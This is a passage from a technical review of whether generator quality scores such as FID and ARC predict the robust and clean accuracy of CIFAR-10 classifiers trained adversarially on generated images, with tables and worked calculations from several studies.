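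The labels probably don't affect every generator equally. StyleGAN's labels may be nearly as good as LaNet's, in which case relabelling its images would change little. The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to labels, because the generators have different designs and training methods. A direct test would be to relabel the four conditional generators' images with LaNet and train four new ResNet-18 classifiers on them, but Sehwag and colleagues don't report one.

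### Clean accuracy after ordinary training

Sehwag and colleagues designed ARC for robust training, but they also checked whether it predicts a generator's usefulness for ordinary training. They point out that ARC correctly ranks the DDPM ahead of StyleGAN, and WGAN-ALP and E2GAN ahead of the generators based on BigGAN. By their account, it misses small variations between models such as WGAN-ALP and E2GAN.

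ARC makes a larger ranking error in the paper's figures. StyleGAN has a far better ARC than WGAN-ALP and E2GAN (0.32 compared with 1.09 and 1.19, where lower is better), but training on its images gave clean accuracy 1.1 and 1.5 points lower than training on theirs. Someone choosing a GAN for ordinary training by ARC alone would have picked the third best of the six. ARC also ranks NDA above DiffBigGAN, although DiffBigGAN's images gave clean accuracy 1.8 points higher.

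These errors are only weak evidence against ARC as a measure of usefulness for robust training. The generators rank differently on robust and clean accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so no single score could match both rankings. Any score that ranked the generators perfectly by robust accuracy would make the same errors as ARC on clean accuracy. A researcher who cares about both has to measure both or decide which matters more.

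FID shows the opposite pattern within each group of generators. It orders them perfectly by clean accuracy but makes one mistake per group for robust accuracy, on pairs that differ by 3.9 and 1.0 points. Much of the argument that FID fails specifically for robustness among generators with the same source of labels rests on WGAN-ALP's 3.9-point lead over E2GAN. ARC orders that pair correctly, although its two values differ by only 0.10.

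### Scoring single images

The synthetic score, which a robust discriminator gives to individual images, provides a test in which all the images come from one generator and one classifier labels them all. Sehwag and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Take six million DDPM images and score each with discriminators trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.25/255.
2. Sort the images by score and divide them into ten groups of 600,000.
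3. For each group, adversarially train a ResNet-18 on its images together with the real training images.
4. Measure robust accuracy on the real test images.

Training on the images that were hardest for the discriminator to tell from real ones gave the highest robust accuracy. The best and worst groups differed by up to four points, far more than the usual variation between repeated runs. The discriminator therefore detects some property of images that matters for robust training, even among images from the same generator.

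Wrong labels could still explain part of the difference. Poor images are also hard to label, so a group with high synthetic scores may contain more wrong labels as well as worse images. Sehwag and colleagues also didn't sort the images by a rival measure, such as distance in Inception features, so the test doesn't show that selecting images with a robust discriminator works better than other methods.

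In practice, the gain from selecting images was much smaller than four points. The next table compares ten million DDPM images chosen at random with the ten million out of fifteen million that had the lowest synthetic scores. The baselines are earlier training methods that used no generated images.

| Network and attack | Baseline | Random images | Selected images | Gain from selection (points) |
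|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 48.7% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 0.1 |
| Wide residual network, ℓ∞ | 53.1% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 67.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.4 |
| Wide residual network, ℓ2 | 73.7% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 |

Selection helped in all four cases, but most of the improvement over the baselines came from using generated images at all. Clean accuracy changed by only −0.1 to +0.3 points. Selection helped more against ℓ2 attacks, even though the discriminators were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

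The gains should be small, because keeping ten of fifteen million images removes only the worst third. Suppose robust accuracy fell linearly by four points from the best tenth of the images to the worst tenth, and a mixture of images gave the average of its parts. The best two thirds would then beat the full set by about 0.7 points. The measured gains range from well below 0.7 points up to that figure. A stricter cut would raise the average quality but leave fewer images to train on, unless the slow DDPM generated many more.

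Ouyang and colleagues tried three other rules for selecting images from a diffusion model, and their results also suggest that selection matters less as the training set grows. The first rule kept the images with the largest gradient of a pretrained classifier's loss, on the theory that a classifier learns most from them. The second used the gradient of the loss under attack, and the third kept the images on which LaNet was most confident.

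| Selection rule | 50,000 images | 200,000 images | One million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient under attack | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |
| Highest LaNet confidence | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |

The choice of rule changed robust accuracy by 5.8 points with 50,000 generated images but by only 0.3 with a million. None of the rules uses a robust discriminator, so the figures don't show how the synthetic score would compare with them.

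### Is the closest generator always the best?

ARC and the synthetic score both favour images close to real ones. Ouyang and colleagues argue that some departures from the real distribution make better training data. In their model, two classes of real data form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, and a generator produces clouds of the same shape centred at cμ and −cμ. At c = 1 the generator is perfect, and at a higher c its classes are further apart than the real ones.

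The number of generated examples sufficient for a robust error of at most 0.1% is provably proportional to 1/c, under certain conditions on the noise and the number of real examples. Doubling the distance between the classes halves this number. The noise in each example stays the same, so averaging fewer examples is enough to find the direction that separates the classes.

Their simulation in 100 dimensions gave the following robust accuracies on real data:

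| Training data | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| Generated, c = 0.5 | 46.1% | 78.5% |
| Generated, c = 1 | 65.6% | 82.4% |
| Generated, c = 1.5 | 76.0% | 83.4% |

The generator with c = 0.5 blurs the differences between classes, and the one with c = 1.5 exaggerates them. Both shift every class by half the length of μ from the real data, so conditional Wasserstein distance can't distinguish them, and neither can ARC if we compute it separately for each class. Yet with ten examples their robust accuracies differ by 30 points, and the generator with c = 1.5 beats the perfect one by 10 points.

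The advantage of c = 1.5 over a perfect generator shrinks to one point with 100 examples. Since a generator can usually supply millions of images, the effect may be small in practice. The simulation also uses two simple clouds, whereas photographs of cats and dogs can't move apart along a single line without changing in other ways.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by changing how a diffusion model generates them. At each denoising step, they move each image's features away from those of other images in the batch. On CIFAR-10, this changed robust accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points compared with the unmodified diffusion model. The largest gain, from 59.03% to 59.74%, came with a million DDPM-based images. Some of the smaller changes are no larger than random variation, so the result only modestly supports the theory. It also gives little reason to think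 that ARC misranks real generators because of this effect.

### No replication so far

No later study appears to have recomputed ARC on the original seven generators or new ones. Ouyang and colleagues credit the conditional Wasserstein distance as an inspiration for selecting images, but the selection rules they tested measure other properties. The claim that ARC ranks generators correctly still rests on Sehwag and colleagues' experiment.

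A replication would be most useful on newer diffusion models, but ARC may have too little range left to rank them. The DDPM already scores 0.06 and the lowest possible value is 0, so generators that beat it would differ from each other by less than 0.06. The smallest gap between neighbours in the original experiment was 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues combined three runs for each generator but don't report how much the runs differed, so it is unclear whether gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 would be meaningful.

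Testing more perturbation budgets near zero would help to separate such low scores. A discriminator larger than a ResNet-18 might help more, by finding differences that survive bigger perturbations, which would raise the scores and spread them out. A replication would then have to rescore the old generators with the larger network.

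## Does a lower FID bring higher robust accuracy among diffusion models?

Among diffusion models, a lower FID has usually gone with higher robust accuracy. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary the quality of one model's images and keep the rest of the training procedure the same. FID predicted robust accuracy poorly across Sehwag and colleagues' seven generators, but six of those were GANs.

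### Changing the number of denoising steps

In early 2023, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without outside photographs all used DDPM images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced these with images from the *elucidating diffusion model* (EDM), which needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. The unconditional EDM has an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.17 for the DDPM, although the two models' images look equally good.

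To find out whether such differences matter, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps from 5 to 40. Too few steps leave larger errors in the images. For each setting, they proceeded as follows:

1. Generate five million images.
2. Score each image by the confidence of an ordinary classifier and keep the top fifth of each class, a million images in all.
3. Adversarially train a wide residual network with 36 million weights for 400 epochs, with 30% real and 70% generated images in each batch.
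4. Run AutoAttack on the real test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

They did this once with a class-conditional EDM and once with an unconditional one, whose images the ordinary classifier labelled.

| Steps | FID, conditional | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
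| 10 | 2.477 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 2.637 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.848 | 91.05% | 63.24% | 1.998 | 89.36% | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 1.963 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| 25 | 1.843 | 91.07% | 63.31% | 1.977 | 89.61% | 62.40% |
| 30 | 1.861 | 91.10% | 63.25% | 1.992 | 89.52% | 62.33% |
| 35 | 1.874 | 91.01% | 63.13% | 2.003 | 89.39% | 62.37% |
| 40 | 1.883 | 91.03% | 63.03% | 2.011 | 89.44% | 62.24% |

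The conditional and unconditional models both had their lowest FID and highest robust accuracy at 20 sampling steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. The rank correlation between lower FID and higher robust accuracy is 0.98 for the conditional images and 0.93 for the unconditional ones.

The evidence is strongest for large differences in quality. When Wang and colleagues trained the 20-step conditional classifier five times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Robust accuracy differs by at most 0.32 points across the six conditional settings from 15 to 40 steps, so retraining could easily reorder some of them.

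In this experiment, each halving of FID added 1.2 to 1.3 points of robust accuracy, both from 5 to 10 sampling steps and from 10 to 20. The effect is therefore roughly logarithmic, and a drop in FID from 2.5 to 1.8 adds about as much as a drop from 35 to 25. Using 50 million conditional images instead of one million, with the same length of training, also added about 1.2 points, although Wang and colleagues filtered only the smaller set.

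Even the poor images from five-step conditional sampling helped, raising the same network's robust accuracy by 3.4 points from the 54.37% it reached without generated images. The 20-step conditional images raised it by 9.0 points. The filter may have narrowed this gap, since the classifier was trained on only the fifth of the images that the filter kept, while the FIDs apparently describe each model's unfiltered output.

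The same reduction in FID doesn't always bring the same gain in robust accuracy. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took an older unconditional diffusion model and improved its sampler, the numerical method that removes the noise, while keeping the generation time about the same. FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. Lower FID again came with higher robust accuracy, but the gain was only about 0.4 to 0.6 points per halving of FID.

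The gain in robust accuracy for a given drop in FID varies even more between datasets. On CIFAR-100, EDM has an FID of 2.09 and the DDPM has 5.58, and a classifier trained with EDM images was 4.3 points more robust than one trained with DDPM images for the same number of epochs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, EDM has an FID of 1.39 and the DDPM has 4.89, which is a larger relative improvement, but the gain was only 0.8 points. The training methods in these comparisons also differ in other ways, including the source of the labels.

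### Conditional images do better than their FID suggests

In this experiment, FID's clearest ranking errors are between conditional and unconditional images. The ten-step conditional images have an FID of 2.48 and gave 62.81% robust accuracy. Six of the unconditional settings have lower FIDs, between 1.96 and 2.01, but gave lower robust accuracy, between 62.24% and 62.45%.

These gaps of 0.36 to 0.57 points are two to three times the typical difference between two runs of the same training. Between two settings of the same model, the one with the lower FID sometimes gives lower robust accuracy, but only by 0.06 points or less.

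Wrong labels could explain the unconditional images' disadvantage, since FID doesn't take labels into account. The classifier that labelled them scored 96.15% on real test images, compared with 99.0% for the one Sehwag and colleagues used. The conditional images could also be better in some way that FID doesn't measure. Relabelling the conditional images with the classifier used for the unconditional ones would distinguish between the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

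The bias is the opposite of the one in the seven-generator comparison, where generators with pseudo-labels did better than expected from their FID, so neither source of labels is better in general.

The source of labels also accounts for part of EDM's advantage over the DDPM. Wang and colleagues list an earlier method that reached 61.51% robust accuracy using a million DDPM images with pseudo-labels. With the same network, batch size and number of epochs, unconditional EDM images gave 62.45% and conditional ones 63.35%. About half of the 1.8-point improvement therefore came with the switch from unconditional to conditional images, which changed FID by only 0.14.

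### A scaling law with FID in it

Wang and colleagues varied image quality for one network and one number of images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied all three together and fitted a formula that predicts a classifier's loss under attack. They used three generators:

- **EDM**, at five settings between 5 and 20 steps, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.82.
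- **PFGM++**, a related model inspired by physics, with an FID of 1.76.
- **Discriminator guidance (DG)**, which uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model's denoising steps, with an FID of 1.65.

They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used no real images in these runs, and each network saw nearly every generated image only once. The results therefore depend more directly on the generated images than the results of Wang and colleagues, who used 30% real images in each batch.

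Both groups trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss on the unmodified image plus β times a penalty for how much the attack changes the network's predictions, with β set to 5. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled this loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, their formula is equivalent to

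$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here β and ε are fitted exponents, unrelated to the β in TRADES and the perturbation budget ε. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

The first term is the loss from using too small a network, and the second is the loss from using too few images. The third is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of a given quality. As FID rises, the third term grows and the second shrinks, so adding more images reduces the loss less when the images are poor.

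Take a network with 267 million weights and 100 million DG images:

1. The network term is 6.69 / 267,000,000^0.24 ≈ 0.064.
2. The data term is 9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28) / 100,000,000^0.23 ≈ 0.109.
3. The remaining term is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 ≈ 0.561.
4. The predicted loss is their sum, about 0.733.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss L to accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives 70.8% under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower, so the prediction there is close to 70%.

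The next table applies the same calculation to other FIDs and amounts of data. The first two columns of predictions are for the same network.

| FID | 5 million images | 100 million images | Unlimited images and network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 59.0% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
| 3.17 | 61.5% | 68.6% | 80.5% |
| 1.65 | 62.7% | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| 0 | 63.7% | 74.3% | 89.8% |

According to the formula, lowering FID raises robust accuracy more when there are more images. Lowering it from 3.17 to 1.65 adds 1.2 points with five million images and 2.2 points with 100 million. Comparing generators on small training sets could therefore understate how much their quality matters in large ones.

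The formula fits poorly once the data include the worst images, with an FID of 35.54. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula, in which poor quality limits how far additional images can help. It replaces the data term with

$$\left(\frac{7000}{D}+(0.007\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}$$

where κ = 0.6 and β = 0.22. Adding images reduces only the first part inside the brackets. The two parts are equal at roughly 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for 6.79 and a billion for 1.82. Beyond these points, more images of the same quality bring little. The published constants are rounded, so the thresholds are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

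Image quality also changes how best to divide training computation between a larger network and more images. With the worst images, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of computation and the best number of images as the 0.27 power, so most additional computation should go to a larger network. With PFGM++ images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, a more even split.

### How far the formula has been tested

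Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the two FID exponents, ε and ζ, from EDM images made with 7, 10 and 20 steps. They then tested the formula on six-step EDM images and PFGM++ images, which they had left out of the fit, and its predictions were accurate for both.

The six-step images are a demanding test of the formula, because their FID of 14.26 is about twice the highest FID used to fit it. PFGM++ is a much easier test, because its FID lies between those of 20-step EDM and DG, and the formula predicts almost the same loss for all three. The PFGM++ check is therefore weak evidence that FID can compare generators of different designs. A different design with an FID of 5 or 10 would have been more informative.

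The formula did help in choosing network and dataset sizes. It implied that Wang and colleagues' best classifier, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for the amount of computation they used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images with the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59%.

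Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images from all three generators, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula predicts about 72.5% under AutoAttack for a network and dataset of this size, and the real images may account for some of the difference. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Both results were records in 2024, when the previous best on RobustBench was about 71%, but later models may have passed them.

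### A ceiling near 90%

The formula predicts a robust accuracy of 89.8% with unlimited images, a network of unlimited size and an FID of 0. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore argue that better generators and more computation can't fully solve the problem. They also estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024, even with unlimited ideal images.

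The ceiling is an extrapolation. The lowest FID in the experiments was 1.65, for which the formula gives a limit of 83.7%. The other six percentage points depend on the assumption that the same curve continues down to an FID of zero. The second formula has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same straight line converts 0.52 to a robust accuracy of 86.8%.

To find out why robust accuracy might stop short of 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Average human accuracy on all 10,000 test images was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. Some of the attacked images no longer showed their original class, and a few clearly showed another. Using GPT-4's answers as well, the team judged 727 images to be invalid in this way.

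The agreement between 89.8% and 90.46% may be partly a coincidence. Three people are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network's weaknesses rather than theirs. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unmodified versions of the 2,629 images, so perturbations don't explain all their errors. The study does show that perturbations within the 8/255 budget can change what some CIFAR-10 images depict, and no improvement in FID could make a classifier correct on those.

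### Eight sets of images from one DDPM

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, tested a wider range of image quality in an unusual setting. They study a *pre-processor*, a small network that cleans up each image before a large pretrained network classifies it. An appendix, apparently added in 2026, examines how the pre-processor's training images affect robustness:

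1. Generate eight sets of 50,000 unlabelled images with one pretrained DDPM, varying the number of steps and the sampler. The usual *stochastic* sampler adds fresh noise at each step, and the *deterministic* one doesn't.
2. Train a pre-processor on each set to reproduce its images and to compute similar features for an image and its attacked version.
3. Put the pre-processor in front of the pretrained network, freeze both, and train a final layer on real, labelled CIFAR-10 images.
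4. Attack the real test images with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Sampler and steps | FID | Inception Score | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 100 | 9.46 | 7.07 | 25.33% | 30.91% |
| Deterministic, 25 | 16.99 | 6.50 | 22.82% | 26.70% |
| Stochastic, 250 | 29.96 | 6.13 | 20.14% | 29.30% |
| Stochastic, 175 | 36.52 | 5.87 | 18.96% | 31.80% |
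| Stochastic, 150 | 44.70 | 5.53 | 17.73% | 9.49% |
| Stochastic, 120 | 61.41 | 4.92 | 15.15% | 8.10% |
| Stochastic, 110 | 69.47 | 4.61 | 13.75% | 7.37% |
| Stochastic, 100 | 76.47 | 4.40 | 12.56% | 7.40% |

Coverage here is based on how many different real images are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image, so it isn't comparable with the coverage score of Naeem and colleagues.

FID misplaces two sets by one place near the bottom and three others by one to three places near the top. Its rank correlation with robust accuracy is

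$$1-\frac{6\times 16}{8\times 63}\approx 0.81$$

Inception Score and coverage put the eight sets in the same order as FID, so their rank correlations are also 0.81. The experiment therefore can't show which of the three scores is the most useful.

Liu and colleagues describe a significant linear relationship, in which each score explains 70% to 76% of the variation in robust accuracy. But the results look more like a step than a line. Accuracy is about 30% for the best four sets and about 8% for the other four. This division alone explains 98% of the variation, although it was chosen after seeing the results. FID separated the two groups but didn't correctly rank the best four sets, among which its rank correlation with robust accuracy is −0.4.

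Some of this could be noise, because Liu and colleagues appear to have trained only one pre-processor per set. The attack is also weak. For a pre-processor trained on real images, doubling the number of PGD steps lowered robust accuracy from 47.99% to 40.31%, so a stronger attack might change the order of the best four. The generated images train the pre-processor rather than the classifier, so the results may not apply to ordinary adversarial training.

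Evidence about real photographs is less direct. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models against attacks with no perturbation budget, such as geometric masks and style changes. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower on average. But DINOv2, trained on carefully selected photographs, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many. Those models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality.

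### Why FID does better here

One explanation is that these experiments mostly keep the generator's design and the source of labels fixed. Taking fewer denoising steps then mainly adds one kind of defect, and FID measures the amount of that defect. Two different generators can have the same FID but different defects, and one generator's defects may harm robust training much more than the other's.

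Wang and colleagues' results support the label part of this explanation. FID ranked settings almost perfectly within each of their two models, and every error larger than the noise came from comparing images whose labels had different sources. But these are only two models, and they may differ in more than their labels.

A fixed design and a fixed source of labels aren't enough to make FID reliable. When Ravuri and Vinyals changed only BigGAN-deep's truncation, which trades variety against how typical the images are, FID had almost no correlation with ordinary accuracy. In the table from Liu and colleagues, all the scores worsen together as the stochastic sampler takes fewer denoising steps, so there is no such trade-off. This contrast suggests that FID's reliability depends on the kind of defect in the images, although the BigGAN experiment didn't involve an adversary.

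The 25-step deterministic images have a much lower FID than the stochastic images made with 250 and 175 steps, but both stochastic sets gave higher robust accuracy. This may be because the two samplers leave different kinds of error in the images. With one run per set, the result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

None of these studies measured which defects the images had, so the idea that FID works because it tracks a single defect is consistent with the data but untested. It could be tested directly by generating images with GANs and diffusion models at several matched FIDs, labeling all the images with one classifier, and training the same network on each set. If robust accuracy still differed between GANs and diffusion models at the same FID, labels couldn't be the reason.

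## What does a fidelity score fail to see?

FID has been a good guide to robust accuracy when one diffusion model's images get worse because it takes fewer denoising steps. Other faults, most clearly wrong labels, make the images less useful for training but barely change FID.

### Wrong labels

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured what label errors do to an image generator:

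1. Replace a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with a different class, picked at random.
2. Train a class-conditional EDM on the result. Train longer when more labels are wrong, so that every model sees the same number of correctly labelled images.
3. Request images of randomly chosen classes, and let an ordinary classifier decide what each image shows.
4. Count how often its answer matches the requested class, and compute FID from 50,000 generated images.

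They did the same with CIFAR-100.

| Wrong training labels | Images matching the requested class, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Images matching the requested class, CIFAR-100 | FID, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 3.49 | 65.2% | 5.38 |
| 9.1% | 84.2% | 3.68 | 54.3% | 5.70 |
| 23.1% | 69.9% | 3.66 | 38.9% | 6.09 |
| 33.3% | 57.9% | 3.66 | 30.4% | 6.12 |
| 50% | 40.6% | 3.62 | 17.0% | 6.28 |

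With half of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, fewer than half of the generated images showed the requested class, but FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62. Among the four generators trained on wrong labels, the one with the most errors had the best FID. On CIFAR-100, FID got steadily worse, but by only 17%, while the share of images matching the requested class fell by about three quarters.

FID changes so little because it pools all the classes. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still helps the generator learn what photographs look like, so the images stay realistic but match the requested class less often. When half the training labels are wrong, a generator that only reproduced those errors would match the requested class about 47% of the time. The measured rate is 40.6%, so this generator introduced additional errors.

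Peng and Jin also tested how much such labels harm a classifier by training ordinary classifiers on real CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong labels. When half of the labels were wrong at random, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4%. When every error moved the label to the next class in the list, so that airplanes were labeled automobiles and automobiles were labeled birds, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 40.7%.

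The pattern of the errors matters that much only when the wrong label is as common as the right one. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 89.2% for random errors and 88.0% for shifted ones. A classifier can apparently tolerate many errors as long as the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image. Fewer errors are needed to make a wrong label as common as the correct one when they mostly fall on a single class, as they might if a labeller often mistook cats for dogs.

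Label errors also lower robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues labelled DDPM images with a classifier that was 74.47% accurate instead of one that was 95.68% accurate, robust accuracy fell by 2.6 points for a wide residual network with 36 million weights and by 3.8 points for one with 267 million.

### Copies and near-duplicates

FID compares generated images with the photographs the generator was trained on, so exact copies of those photographs would get an almost perfect score.

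Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) measured how new generated images are in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and Gowal and colleagues did so again in a revised version of part of that work. For each generated image, they checked whether the nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another generated image. With an ideal generator, all three would be equally common. If generated images resemble each other more than they resemble real ones, most neighbours will be other generated images. The revised version compares the images' Inception features, reduced to the 100 directions in which the real images vary most.

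Gowal and colleagues also matched each generated image to its nearest test image and counted how many different test images were matched.

Even real photographs don't reach every test image, because many photographs share the same nearest neighbour. The CIFAR-10 training images reach 52.3% of the test images, so that is roughly the best value to expect.

Gowal and colleagues compared five generators by adding a million images from each to the real training set. The simplest generator draws from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class. Without generated images, the same network reached 54.44% robust accuracy.

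| Generator | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour is generated | Test images reached | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 39.1% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 33.8% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
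| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 12.2% | 117.62 | 55.37% |

FID ranks the five generators correctly except that it puts StyleGAN2 ahead of the DDPM, which gives it a rank correlation of 0.9 with robust accuracy. Two other scores, the share of generated neighbours and the share of test images reached, rank all five correctly. This is only slight evidence that they are better scores, because they differ from FID on a single pair, and the two generators in that pair reach almost the same number of test images.

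FID ranks the generators much better here than in the seven-generator comparison, where its rank correlation was 0.43. The generators in this table cover a far wider range of quality, which makes them easier to rank. But the size of a difference in FID is still a poor predictor of the size of the benefit. Going from the Gaussian fit to BigGAN lowers FID by 104 and adds 0.6 points of robust accuracy, while going from BigGAN to the DDPM lowers FID by less than 11 and adds 4.7 points.

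Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 has slightly memorized its training set, because more of its images have their nearest neighbour there than in the test set. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for 10,000 images, so it could easily be due to chance.

### What new photographs add

Real photographs from outside CIFAR-10 show more clearly that FID doesn't measure new information. Rebuffi and colleagues used 500,000 photographs from the web collection that its owners later withdrew. The photographs have an FID of 2.80, slightly worse than StyleGAN2's 2.57, but adding them raised the robust accuracy of the 36-million-weight network to 63.05%, 4.9 points more than StyleGAN2's images gave and 2.3 points more than the DDPM's.

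Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs and Gowal and colleagues for 400, so part of the 4.9 points may come from longer training. But the web photographs should also have an advantage because they show cats and trucks that appear nowhere in CIFAR-10, whereas a generator trained on CIFAR-10 can only recombine what its 50,000 images contain. FID measures how closely the features match those of the training set, so this extra information does not improve the score.

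The web photographs do score highest on the neighbour measure. Rebuffi and colleagues summarize the three shares by their entropy, which is at most about 1.10, when the shares are equal. The entropy is 1.09 for the web photographs, 0.97 for the DDPM, 0.68 for BigGAN, 0.46 for VDVAE and 0.09 for the Gaussian fit. Ranking them by robust accuracy gives the same order.

The order no longer holds when we include images that don't come from a generator. *CutMix* cuts a rectangle out of one training photograph and pastes it onto another. The resulting images are close to the originals: 84% of their nearest neighbours are in the training set, and their entropy is only 0.53. Yet CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points, about twice the 1.55 points gained with BigGAN's images. The comparison isn't exact, because CutMix changes the real images during training instead of adding a separate set. But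 it shows that images can be useful without being far from the training set.

### Blurred images can help

The Gaussian fit is a striking case because its images are so poor. Gowal and colleagues made them as follows:

1. Take the 5,000 training images of one class and reduce each to 200 numbers by principal component analysis.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these numbers.
3. Draw new sets of 200 numbers from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and turn them back into images.
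4. Repeat until each class has 100,000 images.

The resulting images are very blurry, and their FID of 117.62 is far worse than that of any trained generator in the comparison. They still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when real images made up 80% of each batch.

That gain comes from the best of several proportions of real images, and the baseline has a standard deviation of 0.39 points over ten runs, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. However, every proportion from 50% to 90% gave an improvement, so the effect is unlikely to be all noise.

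*Mixup*, which blends training photographs, produces images with an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's, but Rebuffi and colleagues gained only 0.91 points from it. Two sources of images whose FIDs differ by a factor of fifteen thus helped about equally. Mixup's images look almost real but are nearly all close to the training set, while the other source's images are new but unrealistic.

Gowal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If the classifier is large enough and trains for long enough, generated images can lead to the best possible classifier under three conditions:

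- The labeller is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and gets a different label.
- The generator has some chance of producing images close to any realistic image.

None of these conditions requires the generated distribution to match the real one. Training on blurry images does no harm to a classifier with unlimited capacity, because it can still learn the right answer everywhere. A close match does matter when capacity is limited, because the classifier has to divide it between realistic and unrealistic images.

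The blurry images don't quite meet the third condition. Images in each class can vary in only 200 of 3,072 directions, so most realistic images have no chance of appearing. The theory makes the result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it.

To test the role of classifier size, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the real data. They trained classifiers on 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them under attack on 10,000 new BigGAN images. When the BigGAN training images covered all ten classes, the network with 267 million weights beat a ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. Only the large network could make good use of the few realistic images among the many blurry ones. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a generator's quality matters less for larger classifiers, as long as its images cover enough of the real distribution.

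Their ImageNet results fit this view loosely. Five million DDPM images raised robust accuracy by only 0.18 points for a ResNet-50 but by 0.86 for the larger ResNet-152. The scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues later fitted suggests the opposite, because part of the loss from a high FID remains even with an unlimited network. Both conclusions are extrapolations to an unlimited classifier, but the scaling law is based on far more training runs with realistic images.

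### Why did StyleGAN images help one group and not the other?

Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2, but Sehwag and colleagues lost 0.6 points with StyleGAN. Filtering, labels and the mixing ratio could each explain the difference.

Filtering is the least likely explanation. For BigGAN and VDVAE, Gowal and colleagues drew five million images and kept the 100,000 in each class that a classifier scored highest. They describe no such step for StyleGAN2, and the generator and the million images used in training have the same FID, 2.57, which filtering would normally change.

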